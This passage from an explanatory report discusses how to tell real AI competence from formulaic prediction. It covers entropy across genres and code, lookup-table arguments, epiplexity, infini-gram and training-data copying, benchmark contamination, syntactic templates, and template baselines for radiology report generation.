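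Laws and recipes are predictable in different ways. When Casalnuovo and colleagues let the table of counts also use phrases from the preceding 5,000 tokens, its entropy dropped by more than a bit per token on federal law but didn't change on recipes. Statutes evidently repeat their own recent wording, while recipes use phrases common to recipes in general. A system given the beginning of a statute therefore already has much of the wording of the rest.

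### The naturalness of software

In 2012 Hindle and colleagues trained n-gram models on human-written programs and found that code was more predictable than English. Their idea, which became known as the naturalness of software, is that programmers write partly for other people to read and so fall into habits, as speakers do. According to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), Hindle and colleagues used their model to suggest code in Eclipse, a program for writing software, with keystroke savings of up to 61% over its built-in suggestions.

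Later work confirmed the difference. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java has 3 to 4 bits less entropy per token than English, which makes its perplexity 8 to 16 times smaller. The gap is roughly 2 to 5 bits with other programming languages, other human languages and other kinds of model.

An obvious explanation for the predictability of code is that a programming language's syntax requires many of the tokens, such as the closing bracket that must follow an opening one. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings by Rahman and colleagues that such tokens make code look more predictable than it is, and that most of the entropy is in the names programmers choose for variables and functions.

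Casalnuovo and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and function words and punctuation from the English. The remaining names and values were harder to predict than code as a whole, as Rahman's findings would suggest. But they were easier to predict than English content words, and the gap between Java and English grew from about 4.3 to 6.6 bits with the neural network. The larger figure is somewhat artificial, because the network treated all but the 75,000 most frequent tokens as a single "unknown" token. But names in code were also more repetitive than English content words in a simple count of repeated sequences, which needed no such limit.

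In the other test, Casalnuovo and colleagues gave the models the grammatical structure of each text along with its words. The gap shrank from about 3.4 bits to 0.9, so grammar accounts for a large part of it. With the structure supplied, 23% of Java tokens were fully predictable, compared with about 5% of English ones. The researchers attribute at least some of the remaining gap to programmers choosing familiar code because it is easier to read.

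Work with low average surprise can still have hard parts. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined bugs and their fixes in ten Java projects and found that code with bugs tends to have higher entropy. The mistakes are concentrated where the code is less predictable, so a good average on the routine lines is weak evidence of how a system handles those places.

The same is true of a bank's letters. Suppose a letter about a loan has 200 tokens averaging 0.3 bits of surprise each, or 60 bits in total, and the bank approves half of its applicants. The decision accounts for 1 of those 60 bits. Entropy mostly measures how predictable the wording is, even though the predictability of the answer may depend on a single token.

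### Measures that disagree

"Entropy" in a study of genres can mean the entropy of single words rather than the entropy rate. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2025), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, calculated single-word entropy for six collections of more than a billion words each by counting how often each word occurred and ignoring the order. English Twitter posts had higher entropy than English books because informal writers use slang, abbreviations and unusual spellings, which spread the counts over more words.

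This doesn't make tweets harder to predict than books. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary language of two words, g and m. In the text "gmmgmgmggm" each word occurs five times, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. The text "gmgmgmgmgm" would have the same single-word entropy, although anyone who notices the alternation can predict the rest perfectly. Shuffling the words of a novel wouldn't change its single-word entropy either.

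Genres differ in predictability mainly in their word sequences. In Casalnuovo and colleagues' plots of word frequency, the curves for the practical and literary collections were almost the same for single words and separated only for strings of two or three words. Bizzoni and colleagues found a similar mismatch in novels. Bestsellers used a wider range of words in each 100-word stretch than the other groups, but their prose was easier to predict.

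Other measures can reverse the ranking. Kalimeri, Constantoudis and colleagues (2012), in *Entropy analysis of word-length series of natural language texts*, replaced every word with its number of letters and measured the entropy of the resulting numbers. In both English and Greek, political and economic news had the highest entropy, sports news was lower and literature was lowest, mainly because the news used words of five to ten letters more evenly. This difference in style has little to do with how well someone could guess the next sentence. To judge whether a system could succeed in a domain by using stock wording, an evaluator needs to measure how surprising each token is given the text before it.

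### What distorts an entropy figure

Even with the right measure, short texts can look less predictable than they are. The first few tokens are hard to predict because nothing yet shows what the text is about, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) describe a model that answered a request for a very short story with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. They solved the problem by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens. This way, stories from untrained-assistant versions of the two models averaged about 2 nats per token.

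*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) found the same sharp fall in surprise at the start of news articles. Giving the model the headline made the opening words much easier to predict but made little difference after 100 words. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by using the slope of a line, since a fixed amount of extra surprise at the start of every story raises the whole line without making it steeper. Coverage has the opposite bias, so short texts alone could make a genre such as beer labels seem highly formulaic by coverage and less so by entropy.

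Figures per token also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 400 nats on the same passage. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, the averages are 3.1 and 2.0 nats per token, although the models predicted the passage equally well. Verma and colleagues added up the surprise of the tokens in each word to report results per word. Dividing the total by the number of characters also works. Neither method makes code fully comparable with English, because a semicolon in a program and a word in a sentence have such different functions.

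The choice of scoring model affects the measurement even when the tokenizer stays the same. Verma and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 had lower surprise on newspaper articles, and that further training on news lowered it again, especially at the beginning. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the original and fully trained versions of OLMo-2 to score stories written by several versions of the model. The trained version's surprise was 0.43 nats per token higher than the original's on stories the original wrote, and 0.58 nats lower on stories the trained version wrote. Switching the scoring model therefore changed the difference between the two sets of stories by about 1 nat per token. Some of this change arises because models predict their own writing well, so a system's own output is a poor sample for measuring a genre.

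Finally, a model may assign high probability to a text because the text was in its training data. Verma and colleagues therefore used news articles from after GPT-2's training as well as older ones from the *New York Times*. The Reddit stories were online years before Llama-3.3 existed, so 2.56 nats may be somewhat low for new stories of the same kind. This is less of a problem for the result about canonical novels, which had the highest perplexity even though it would have been lowered if they were in GPT-2's training data.

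### Counting plausible replies

An entropy rate can be turned into a rough number of different texts. If the average surprise is $h$ nats per token, a typical text of $N$ tokens has a probability of about $e^{-hN}$. Together the typical texts account for nearly all of the probability, so there must be about

$$e^{hN}$$

of them. At 2.56 nats per token, a reply of 20 tokens has $e^{51.2}$, or roughly $10^{22}$, typical versions. At 1 bit per token it has $2^{20}$, about a million.

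These counts are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The formula is accurate only for long texts, and short ones vary a lot. Because cross-entropy is an upper limit on entropy, the true count may be much smaller. If the real rate were 2 nats, the count would drop from $10^{22}$ to about $10^{17}$. Many of the versions would also differ only in wording.

The calculation helps with a thought experiment from 1981. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a given length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and copies out the next line. Block argued that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own, and that behaviour alone therefore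 can't establish intelligence.

The table needs only one good reply to each possible message from the judge, so its size depends on how many such messages there are. If the messages are 20 tokens long and as varied as the Reddit fiction, the table needs about $10^{22}$ rows for the first message alone. At 100 bytes a row, that would fill more than a trillion one-terabyte drives. Each further message multiplies the number of rows by about $10^{22}$, so a conversation with 100 such messages would take about $10^{2224}$ rows, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

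At 1 bit per token, the first message needs about a million rows, or 100 megabytes, which would fit on any phone. Two messages need about a trillion rows, or 110 terabytes, which a company could afford to store but nobody could write by hand. Three need about $10^{18}$ rows. A table is therefore feasible if the domain is highly predictable and the exchange is short, or if earlier messages don't affect the right reply. If each question stands alone, a million rows would cover the whole conversation.

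Block's point was about what is possible in principle, so the size of the lookup table doesn't refute it. But the size does affect how we should interpret a system's performance, because a system could realistically be looking up its answers at a narrow help desk, though not in long, open-ended conversations.

A system that doesn't use a lookup table could still be using other shortcuts. One template, such as "Your flight to [city] leaves at [time]", covers thousands of sentences. A program can also react to a keyword and ignore most of the message, so that every message containing "refund" gets the same answer. If a few hundred requests make up most of a help desk's traffic, a system with tables or templates for only those requests could answer most customers correctly and still have no way to handle the rest.

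### Predictable in principle, hard in practice

The most serious objection to using entropy is that a predictable answer may still be hard to find. The digits of pi have an entropy rate of zero, since a short program can produce as many as anyone wants. But someone who can't compute or recall them has a one in ten chance of guessing each digit, and a one in ten billion chance of guessing ten in a row. A system that correctly continues pi from an obscure position has therefore shown some competence. The same goes for multiplying two large numbers or finding the best move in chess, where the rules determine the answer in principle.

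The objection is right about the true entropy rate, but researchers never measure that directly. They measure the surprise of a particular model. A model that can't compute pi and hasn't memorised its digits has a surprise of 2.3 nats per digit, the same as for random digits. Judging a claim of competence requires knowing how predictable the domain is to a system without the skill. Low surprise in a crude model shows that the domain is easy to predict, but if only a highly capable model has low surprise, that may be a result of the skill being tested.

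*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for observers with limited computation. One of its examples is the pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient procedure can tell from a random one. If the seed has $k$ bits and the output has $n$, the output's Shannon entropy is only $k$ bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic limit on computing time, the entropy is close to $n$. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers believe.

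Their theory separates what such an observer can learn from what stays unpredictable. Imagine compressing a set of data by writing a program that predicts it, and then recording whatever the program fails to predict. The program has to run within a time limit $T$. The best one, $P^*$, makes the total length as small as possible:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

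Here $X$ is the data, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The expected length of the remainder is the time-bounded entropy. (V-information, an earlier measure, also depends on what a limited class of models can make use of.)

A string such as 010101 repeated many times is low in both entropy and epiplexity, since a tiny program predicts all of it. Random passwords have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues expect pictures of animals to have more epiplexity, since a model has to learn complicated patterns to predict them. They also point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned superhuman play from only the rules of its games. The rules are short but the trained network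 is large, so classical information theory has trouble explaining where the network's information came from.

The distinction suggests defining a formulaic domain more exactly, as one with little left to predict and little to learn, so that a short program would do nearly as well as a sophisticated one. Good performance is better evidence of competence in a domain that is predictable only to a system that has learned a great deal.

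Epiplexity doesn't directly measure difficulty, though. The digits of pi have little of it under any time limit, because a short program generates them all given enough time and they look random given too little. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, but stress that it doesn't show whether the patterns a model learns are relevant to any particular task.

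Training a neural network on a genre gives an estimate of how much there is to learn from it. During training, the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls and then levels off. The simpler of two estimation methods takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the curve flattens almost at once, there was little to learn, or at least little that this kind of network could learn.

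An evaluator can get some of the same information with less effort by comparing a weak model with a stronger one. Casalnuovo and colleagues' results allow this comparison for Java and English. On Java, adding the recent wording of the same file to a table of three-word counts cut the surprise by about 1.2 bits per token, and switching to a neural network cut it by only another 0.15. On English, the recent wording didn't help, but the neural network cut the surprise by about 1.5 bits. A program that only counts phrases could therefore predict most of what the neural network could in Java, so writing code that looks normal is weak evidence that a system can program.

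## Checking how much could come from training text

A text can be hard for people to predict and still be familiar to a particular AI system. Nobody can guess the serial number in a software manual, but a model trained on hundreds of copies of the manual may complete the number from its first few digits. Conversely, nurses may find their hospital's discharge letters easy to predict, although no AI developer has had access to them. Both predictability and familiarity lower cross-entropy, so researchers search the training text itself for matches to tell them apart.

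*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a finding by Huang and colleagues that models memorise low-entropy, or predictable, text more easily. So if a formulaic domain is in the training corpus at all, a model has probably memorised much of it word for word.

### Looking up the next token

The traditional tool for searching a corpus is a table of n-gram counts, which becomes too big as n grows. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token strings alone would take up 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a sorted index called a suffix array, which handles strings of any length.

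A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The string "aabaca" has six of them, which in alphabetical order are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same string next to each other. The first four begin with "a", for example, so "a" occurs four times. To count a string, a program only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with it. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in the corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

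Infini-gram uses the index to predict the next token of a text:

1. Find the longest string at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Call it $s$.
2. Look up every occurrence of $s$ and count the tokens that came next.
3. Divide the count for each next token $w$ by the total:

$$P(w \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of" and the longest ending of it that appears in the corpus is "tablet whole with a glass of". If that string occurs 20 times, 19 times before "water" and once before "milk", infini-gram gives "water" a probability of 95%. A 5-gram model would use only "with a glass of", after which "wine" might be more common than "water".

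Liu, Min and colleagues tested the method on human-written documents from the Pile, a public corpus that includes web pages, books, code and emails. They used a separate part of the Pile, with 360 billion tokens, as the lookup corpus. They counted a prediction as correct if infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above 50%. Infini-gram was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 16 tokens long, including the predicted token, it was correct more than 75% of the time. For over half of all tokens, the lookup corpus contained only one continuation, which was right 75% of the time.

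### What the 47% means

A system that can only search stored text can therefore predict almost half of the next tokens in ordinary documents. In the likelihood ratio, this is an unskilled pass rate for next-token prediction. Many of the correct predictions are easy. Liu, Min and colleagues found that infini-gram was often good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases and names that had already begun, but not very good at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

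A neural language model could predict "water" because the sentence was in its training text or because it has learned how people take tablets, so the result doesn't show that such models work by copying. Infini-gram and neural models also succeed on partly different tokens. Where Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, gave the actual token a very low probability, infini-gram was still right more than 20% of the time. Combining infini-gram with the largest Llama-2 model lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20 on the Pile's test documents.

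Predicting nearly half of the tokens is also far from being able to write. In the test, each prediction followed text written by a person, so a mistake never affected the next prediction. When a system writes its own text, every mistake becomes part of the prompt. In preliminary experiments, Liu, Min and colleagues found that adding infini-gram could make open-ended writing worse, because it sometimes chose an irrelevant token and the text went off topic.

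The 47% also depends on how the researchers cleaned the corpus. They removed documents that shared too many n-grams with the test documents, since infini-gram could otherwise have copied from another version of the same document. But they point out that an identical sentence may be either a leaked test item or an ordinary quotation. The choice of what to remove matters most in formulaic genres. If someone removed every medicine leaflet that shared several sentences with the test leaflets, few might be left to search, and the genre would look less familiar than it is.

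An evaluator could run the same procedure on human-written text from a single domain to find out how much of the text's wording a lookup could supply. This would not show how many of the domain's answers a lookup could supply.

### How much models copied

Infini-gram measures how well a corpus predicts human writing. Another approach is to measure how much of a model's own writing was already in its training corpus. This requires a human baseline, because people repeat each other too. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced a set of tests called RAVEN. They gave models the beginnings of documents and compared the models' continuations with the human originals. For three small models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word strings were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. But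 strings of more than six words were new more often in the models' writing than in the human text. For one of the models, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had.

The models occasionally copied very long passages, in GPT-2's case sometimes more than 1,000 words. The Wikipedia training set had 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, with many sentences repeated from one to the next. All three small models wrote the same 100-word string from these articles, which occurs 56 times in the training set because the genre is so formulaic.

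Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the comparison with larger models (the Pythia family) and a far larger corpus (the Pile). A quarter of the Pile's held-out documents shared a 50-token string with the training data, so they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected as the human baseline instead. In the largest Pythia model's output, 93% of ten-token strings were new, compared with 98% in the human text. For two-token strings, the model's share of new strings was higher than the human text's, at 8% compared with 5%.

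Both results are the reverse of RAVEN's. Merrill and colleagues suggest that model and corpus size may explain the difference for short strings. Duplicates in RAVEN's human baseline might also explain some of the difference for long ones. Merrill and colleagues also found that larger models wrote less novel text, whereas RAVEN had found no clear effect of size. For each token, they measured the longest string ending there that also appears in the corpus. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the human text.

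These results come from models that are now old, and they depend on settings. When the largest Pythia model was set to favour more probable tokens (a "temperature" of 0.5), the share of new ten-token strings fell from 93% to 71%. Many of the copied strings were software licences and standard lines of code, which human programmers also copy.

Exact matching treats any rewording as new. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead compared passages using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. For each piece of a model's writing, they found the closest training passage and divided the similarity between the two by the typical figure for human text. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. Correct answers to the arithmetic problems in GSM8K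 were closer to the training text than correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of ways to write out a correct calculation. In SmolLM2, the larger model's writing was again less novel than the smaller one's. Further training to follow instructions made the models' answers more novel.

Novelty isn't always a good sign. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that AI-written text with many new n-grams often makes less sense in context. Davydov and colleagues also counted a doubtful answer as correct and highly novel. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the instruction-trained model warned of a blocked digestive system, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through.

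### Facts, reasoning and phrase pairs

A short answer such as "Paris" always matches the training text, so counting novel strings can't show whether a model memorised the answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, addressed this with a measure called distributional memorization, which tests whether a model is more confident in answers that occur more often alongside the question in its training data. It works as follows:

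1. Pair phrases from the questions in a test with phrases of similar meaning from the answers.
2. For each pair, count the training documents that contain both phrases, and divide by the count for the question phrase alone. If 1,000 documents mention "the author of Hamlet" and 400 of them also mention "William Shakespeare", the result is 0.4.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the answer phrase when it sees the question.
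4. Rank the pairs by each of the two figures and calculate how well the rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

With $x$ for question phrases, $y$ for answer phrases and $\rho$ for the rank correlation,

$$\text{memorization} = \rho\big(\log P_{\text{corpus}}(y \mid x),\ \log P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

For Pythia models, the correlation reached more than 0.35 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It was lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Within MMLU, it was generally higher for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions. It was not statistically significant on translation or GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual questions depend more on memorisation, while translation and reasoning depend more on generalisation.

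The contrast is plausible, but the evidence about reasoning is weak, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems and so could barely do the task. A correlation with frequency also doesn't prove rote learning, since a well-read person is surest of the facts that most books mention. The lack of a correlation on GSM8K is compatible with Davydov and colleagues' finding that correct solutions resemble training text, because a model can write a solution in the usual form without being more confident about the phrases that occur most often.

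Wang and colleagues also found that larger models produced more new phrase pairs when translating, which seems to contradict Merrill and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Merrill and colleagues prompting the models with text like the training data, which encourages memorisation. This can't fully explain it, because Merrill and colleagues used no prompt when they compared model sizes. But models also tend to produce text like their training data when they have no prompt, whereas translation requires more unusual text.

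### Tracing a single answer

Since 2025, people have been able to search training data for the wording of an individual answer while reading it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended infini-gram to search all the training data of the OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. OLMoTrace finds every string in the answer that occurs in the data and isn't part of a longer match. It keeps the strings with the least probable combinations of tokens, which are usually long and contain uncommon words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each string, merges overlapping strings, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation.

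In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found a word-for-word match in the training data for one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. That line would read the same whether the model recalled it or worked it out. The match also doesn't show how the model found the other steps. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the answer. The document shows only one way the model could have arrived at that answer.

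The absence of a match can be just as hard to interpret. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine an OLMo model's judgements on moral questions. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. OLMoTrace looks for long, unusual strings, and a decision can be a single word, so it would find few matches there even if the model had copied its decisions.

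Exact search also fails when someone makes small changes to copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer comes first in the results.

Most developers don't publish their training data, which is the most serious limit on this check. An evaluator can search public corpora for a test item, and if it appears there, a model trained on web text has probably seen it. Finding no match proves little, because the developer may have used books, licensed data or AI-written exercises that aren't public. For closed models, evaluators must rely on indirect evidence, such as ratings of how unusual each item is or the effect of altering the task.

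### Contamination by reworded test items

Developers usually check for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, by searching for shared strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how much this misses by looking for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, one test item requires a program that turns a list of lists into a single list. The training data included a program that did this under another name and by a different method.

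Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, covering a 1% sample of its main training text and all the data for its further training. They used embeddings to find similar items and a language model to decide which were duplicates. They found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces test set, which come from programming competitions. The most effective standard method for removing contamination caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and fewer than 1% of the MBPP ones.

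This can happen without anyone leaking a benchmark. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so a large collection of code will almost certainly include it. The search also found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained, by mistake, exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates improve scores by training models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. This is better evidence of cause than a search, because they could compare the same model before and after training. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those items and the other half, which the model hadn't seen. Training on texts that were only similar to the test items made almost no difference. When duplicates made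 up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

The models had evidently learned something, since they improved on new items. But their scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, which suggests that they had learned to solve MuSR problems in particular. The comparison benchmarks were imperfect, though. The comparison for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored barely above chance, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

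Such learning is still real competence at the kind of problem in the benchmark, but it makes the score weaker evidence of general programming or reasoning ability.

### Formulaic domains and formulaic writers

When AI-written reports in a domain are full of stock phrases, either the domain or the model may be formulaic. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on the same tasks. They labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for the most frequent sequences of labels, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" use the same template, though "a" is the only word they share in the same position.

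In summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' texts contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 38% of human texts. In Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments, the figures were 88% for models and 83% for people. This suggests that models add templates of their own to film summaries, whereas medical reviews are formulaic whether a model or a person writes them.

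Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, which complicates the comparison. The table below shows the researchers' results for several models, including a rate adjusted for length.

| Writer | Film summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words | Medical reviews with a template | Templates per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 4.0 | 83% | 4.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 97% | 4.1 | 74% | 3.0 |
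| GPT-4o | 98% | 4.1 | 96% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99% | 15.1 | 99.5% | 3.0 |

The figure for people is 46% here, rather than 38%, because it excludes the original reviews. Per word, OLMo and GPT-4o used only slightly more templates in film summaries than people did, while Llama-3 used almost four times as many. In medical reviews, all three used fewer than people did. The share of texts with a template therefore exaggerates how formulaic some of the models were.

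The templates seem to come from the training data. About three-quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common patterns in a sample of its training data, compared with about a third of other sequences. So a model can write a new sentence that still follows a very common pattern.

Specific phrases give clearer evidence of a formulaic writer. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts from many genres and asked them to continue in the same style. The phrase "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the AI continuations and never in the human originals. Both followed the same openings, so genre can't explain the difference. The phrase was common in instruction-trained models from several companies, but rare or absent in models without that training. Milička and colleagues suggest that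 it may have spread because developers train models on text written by other models.

These habits change, so a list of AI phrases from one year may be a poor guide to the next year's models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. The typical model no longer used "delve" or "tapestry", once notorious as signs of AI writing, more often than people had before ChatGPT. But every model used far more dashes than people did, and which models seemed most repetitive depended on the kind of writing.

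To measure how formulaic a domain is, an evaluator should count phrases in human writing, preferably from before chatbots became common. Otherwise, a phrase that chatbots favor, such as "a testament to the", might be mistaken for a convention of the domain. Old texts can mislead too, because conventions and technology change. Roongta and colleagues' human emails come from the energy company Enron and contain no long dashes, which may reflect typing habits at the time as much as how people write emails.

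## Comparing a system with one that lacks the skill

Searching the training text shows what a model could have copied, but not how often it would pass by copying or guessing. An evaluator can measure that most directly by giving the same test to a blind baseline, a system that can't have the skill. The baseline's score estimates the unskilled pass rate in the likelihood ratio, and the evaluator credits the tested system only with performance above that score.

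The baseline should be the best system anyone can build without the information or skill in question. The claim determines what the baseline must lack. If the claim is that a system can read X-rays, the baseline can use any pattern in how radiologists write, as long as it has no access to X-rays.

### Four kinds of baseline

Most blind baselines are one of the four kinds below, which the table illustrates with a bank that decides on loans.

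| Baseline | What it does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Produces the same text for every case | Sends every applicant the bank's most common letter |
| Hidden input | Does the task without the part of the input that matters | Decides from forms with the income and debts blacked out |
| Majority answer | Always gives the most common answer | Approves everyone |
| Inactive agent | Takes no action | Leaves every application untouched |

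A fixed template mainly shows how predictable the wording is, and always giving the most common answer shows how predictable the answers are. Hiding the input can show both, and can also reveal that the model has already trained on the questions. For systems that act, such as one that books flights, the comparison is an agent that does nothing. For conversation, an evaluator can use a set of stock replies.

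### Radiology reports and the normal template

Chest X-ray reports suit a fixed template. In *Replace and Report*, Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023) wrote one with 23 sentences about normal findings, such as "Both lung fields are clear" and "Heart size is within normal limits". Their program replaces only the sentences that conflict with an abnormal finding. They note that even when an organ is abnormal, the report usually has more normal sentences than abnormal ones. A template that never mentions disease can therefore get much of a sick patient's report right.

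Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, used such a template to judge AI systems that write radiology reports. They first needed a way to count medical errors that ignores differences in wording. RadMatch compares an AI report with the radiologist's own report, the reference, in three steps:

1. A language model splits both reports into single findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), and rates each as critical, urgent, notable or routine.
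2. It matches findings that describe the same thing, however each report words them.
3. Fixed rules and the language model grade the differences. Errors include findings that the AI report misses or contradicts, and abnormalities that it mentions without support in the reference.

The main score is the number of significant errors per report, which leaves out errors about routine findings. When radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed less often with its severity ratings, downgrading 25 of the 100 errors it had rated significant.

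The template contains only normal findings and is the same for every patient in a dataset. For chest X-rays, Corbière and colleagues used the normal findings section that appeared verbatim most often in the dataset's training reports. They tested 10 chest X-ray models on three datasets and 13 CT models on four. The table shows significant errors per report and includes a blank report as a further comparison.

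| Dataset | Type of scan | Best model | Template | Blank report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 2.08 | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| IU-Xray | Chest X-ray | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CheXpert Plus | Chest X-ray | 2.19 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| CT-RATE | Chest CT | 1.67 | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| CTRG-Chest | Chest CT | 2.63 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| AMOS-MM | Abdomen and pelvis CT | 2.79 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Merlin-CT | Abdomen CT | 5.38 | 5.34 | 5.40 |

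On MIMIC-CXR, which covers emergency patients and inpatients, three of the ten models beat the template and seven did worse. The weakest made 3.31 significant errors per report, more than a blank page would. On IU-Xray, the best model made 0.37 and the template 0.38, a difference well within statistical error. Most of the IU-Xray patients were healthy, so there was little to miss. The best model shows clear evidence of using the image only on MIMIC-CXR, although the models' scores alone might suggest that AI reads the IU-Xray images almost perfectly and struggles with MIMIC-CXR.

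The CT models did much worse. Of 41 combinations of model and dataset, 38 were statistically worse than the template, one was level with it and two beat it. The models found some abnormalities but usually added more false ones. Some of their claims had little to do with the scan. One model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the patients whose reference mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference didn't. Another, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the Merlin-CT patients whose reference described a prostate.

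A model can detect disease and still only tie with the template. The best model on Merlin-CT correctly reported about a quarter of the significant findings, compared with 1% for the template, but its false claims cancelled out the benefit. The template makes almost no false claims because it never reports disease. If a false claim counted only half as much as a missed finding, 7 of the 41 CT runs would beat the template instead of 2. The comparison therefore measures whether the reports are better than the template on balance, which depends on how much harm false claims do.

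Corbière and colleagues also warn that the count depends on the reference report being complete. A radiologist may leave out a real abnormality, and RadMatch would then penalise a model for reporting it. For the best model to tie with the template, 69% of its unsupported claims would have to be acceptable on AMOS-MM and 43% on CTRG-Chest, so omissions are unlikely to explain the template's lead on those datasets. On Merlin-CT, 3% would be enough, so it is much less certain that the template is better there.

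The template also shows that scoring wording can be misleading. ROUGE-L, a common measure of how much wording two texts share, ranked the template above every model on both chest CT datasets, while measures that check for particular diseases ranked it last. The template scored high on ROUGE-L because its wording was predictable, even though its reports had almost no diagnostic content.

### An agent that does nothing

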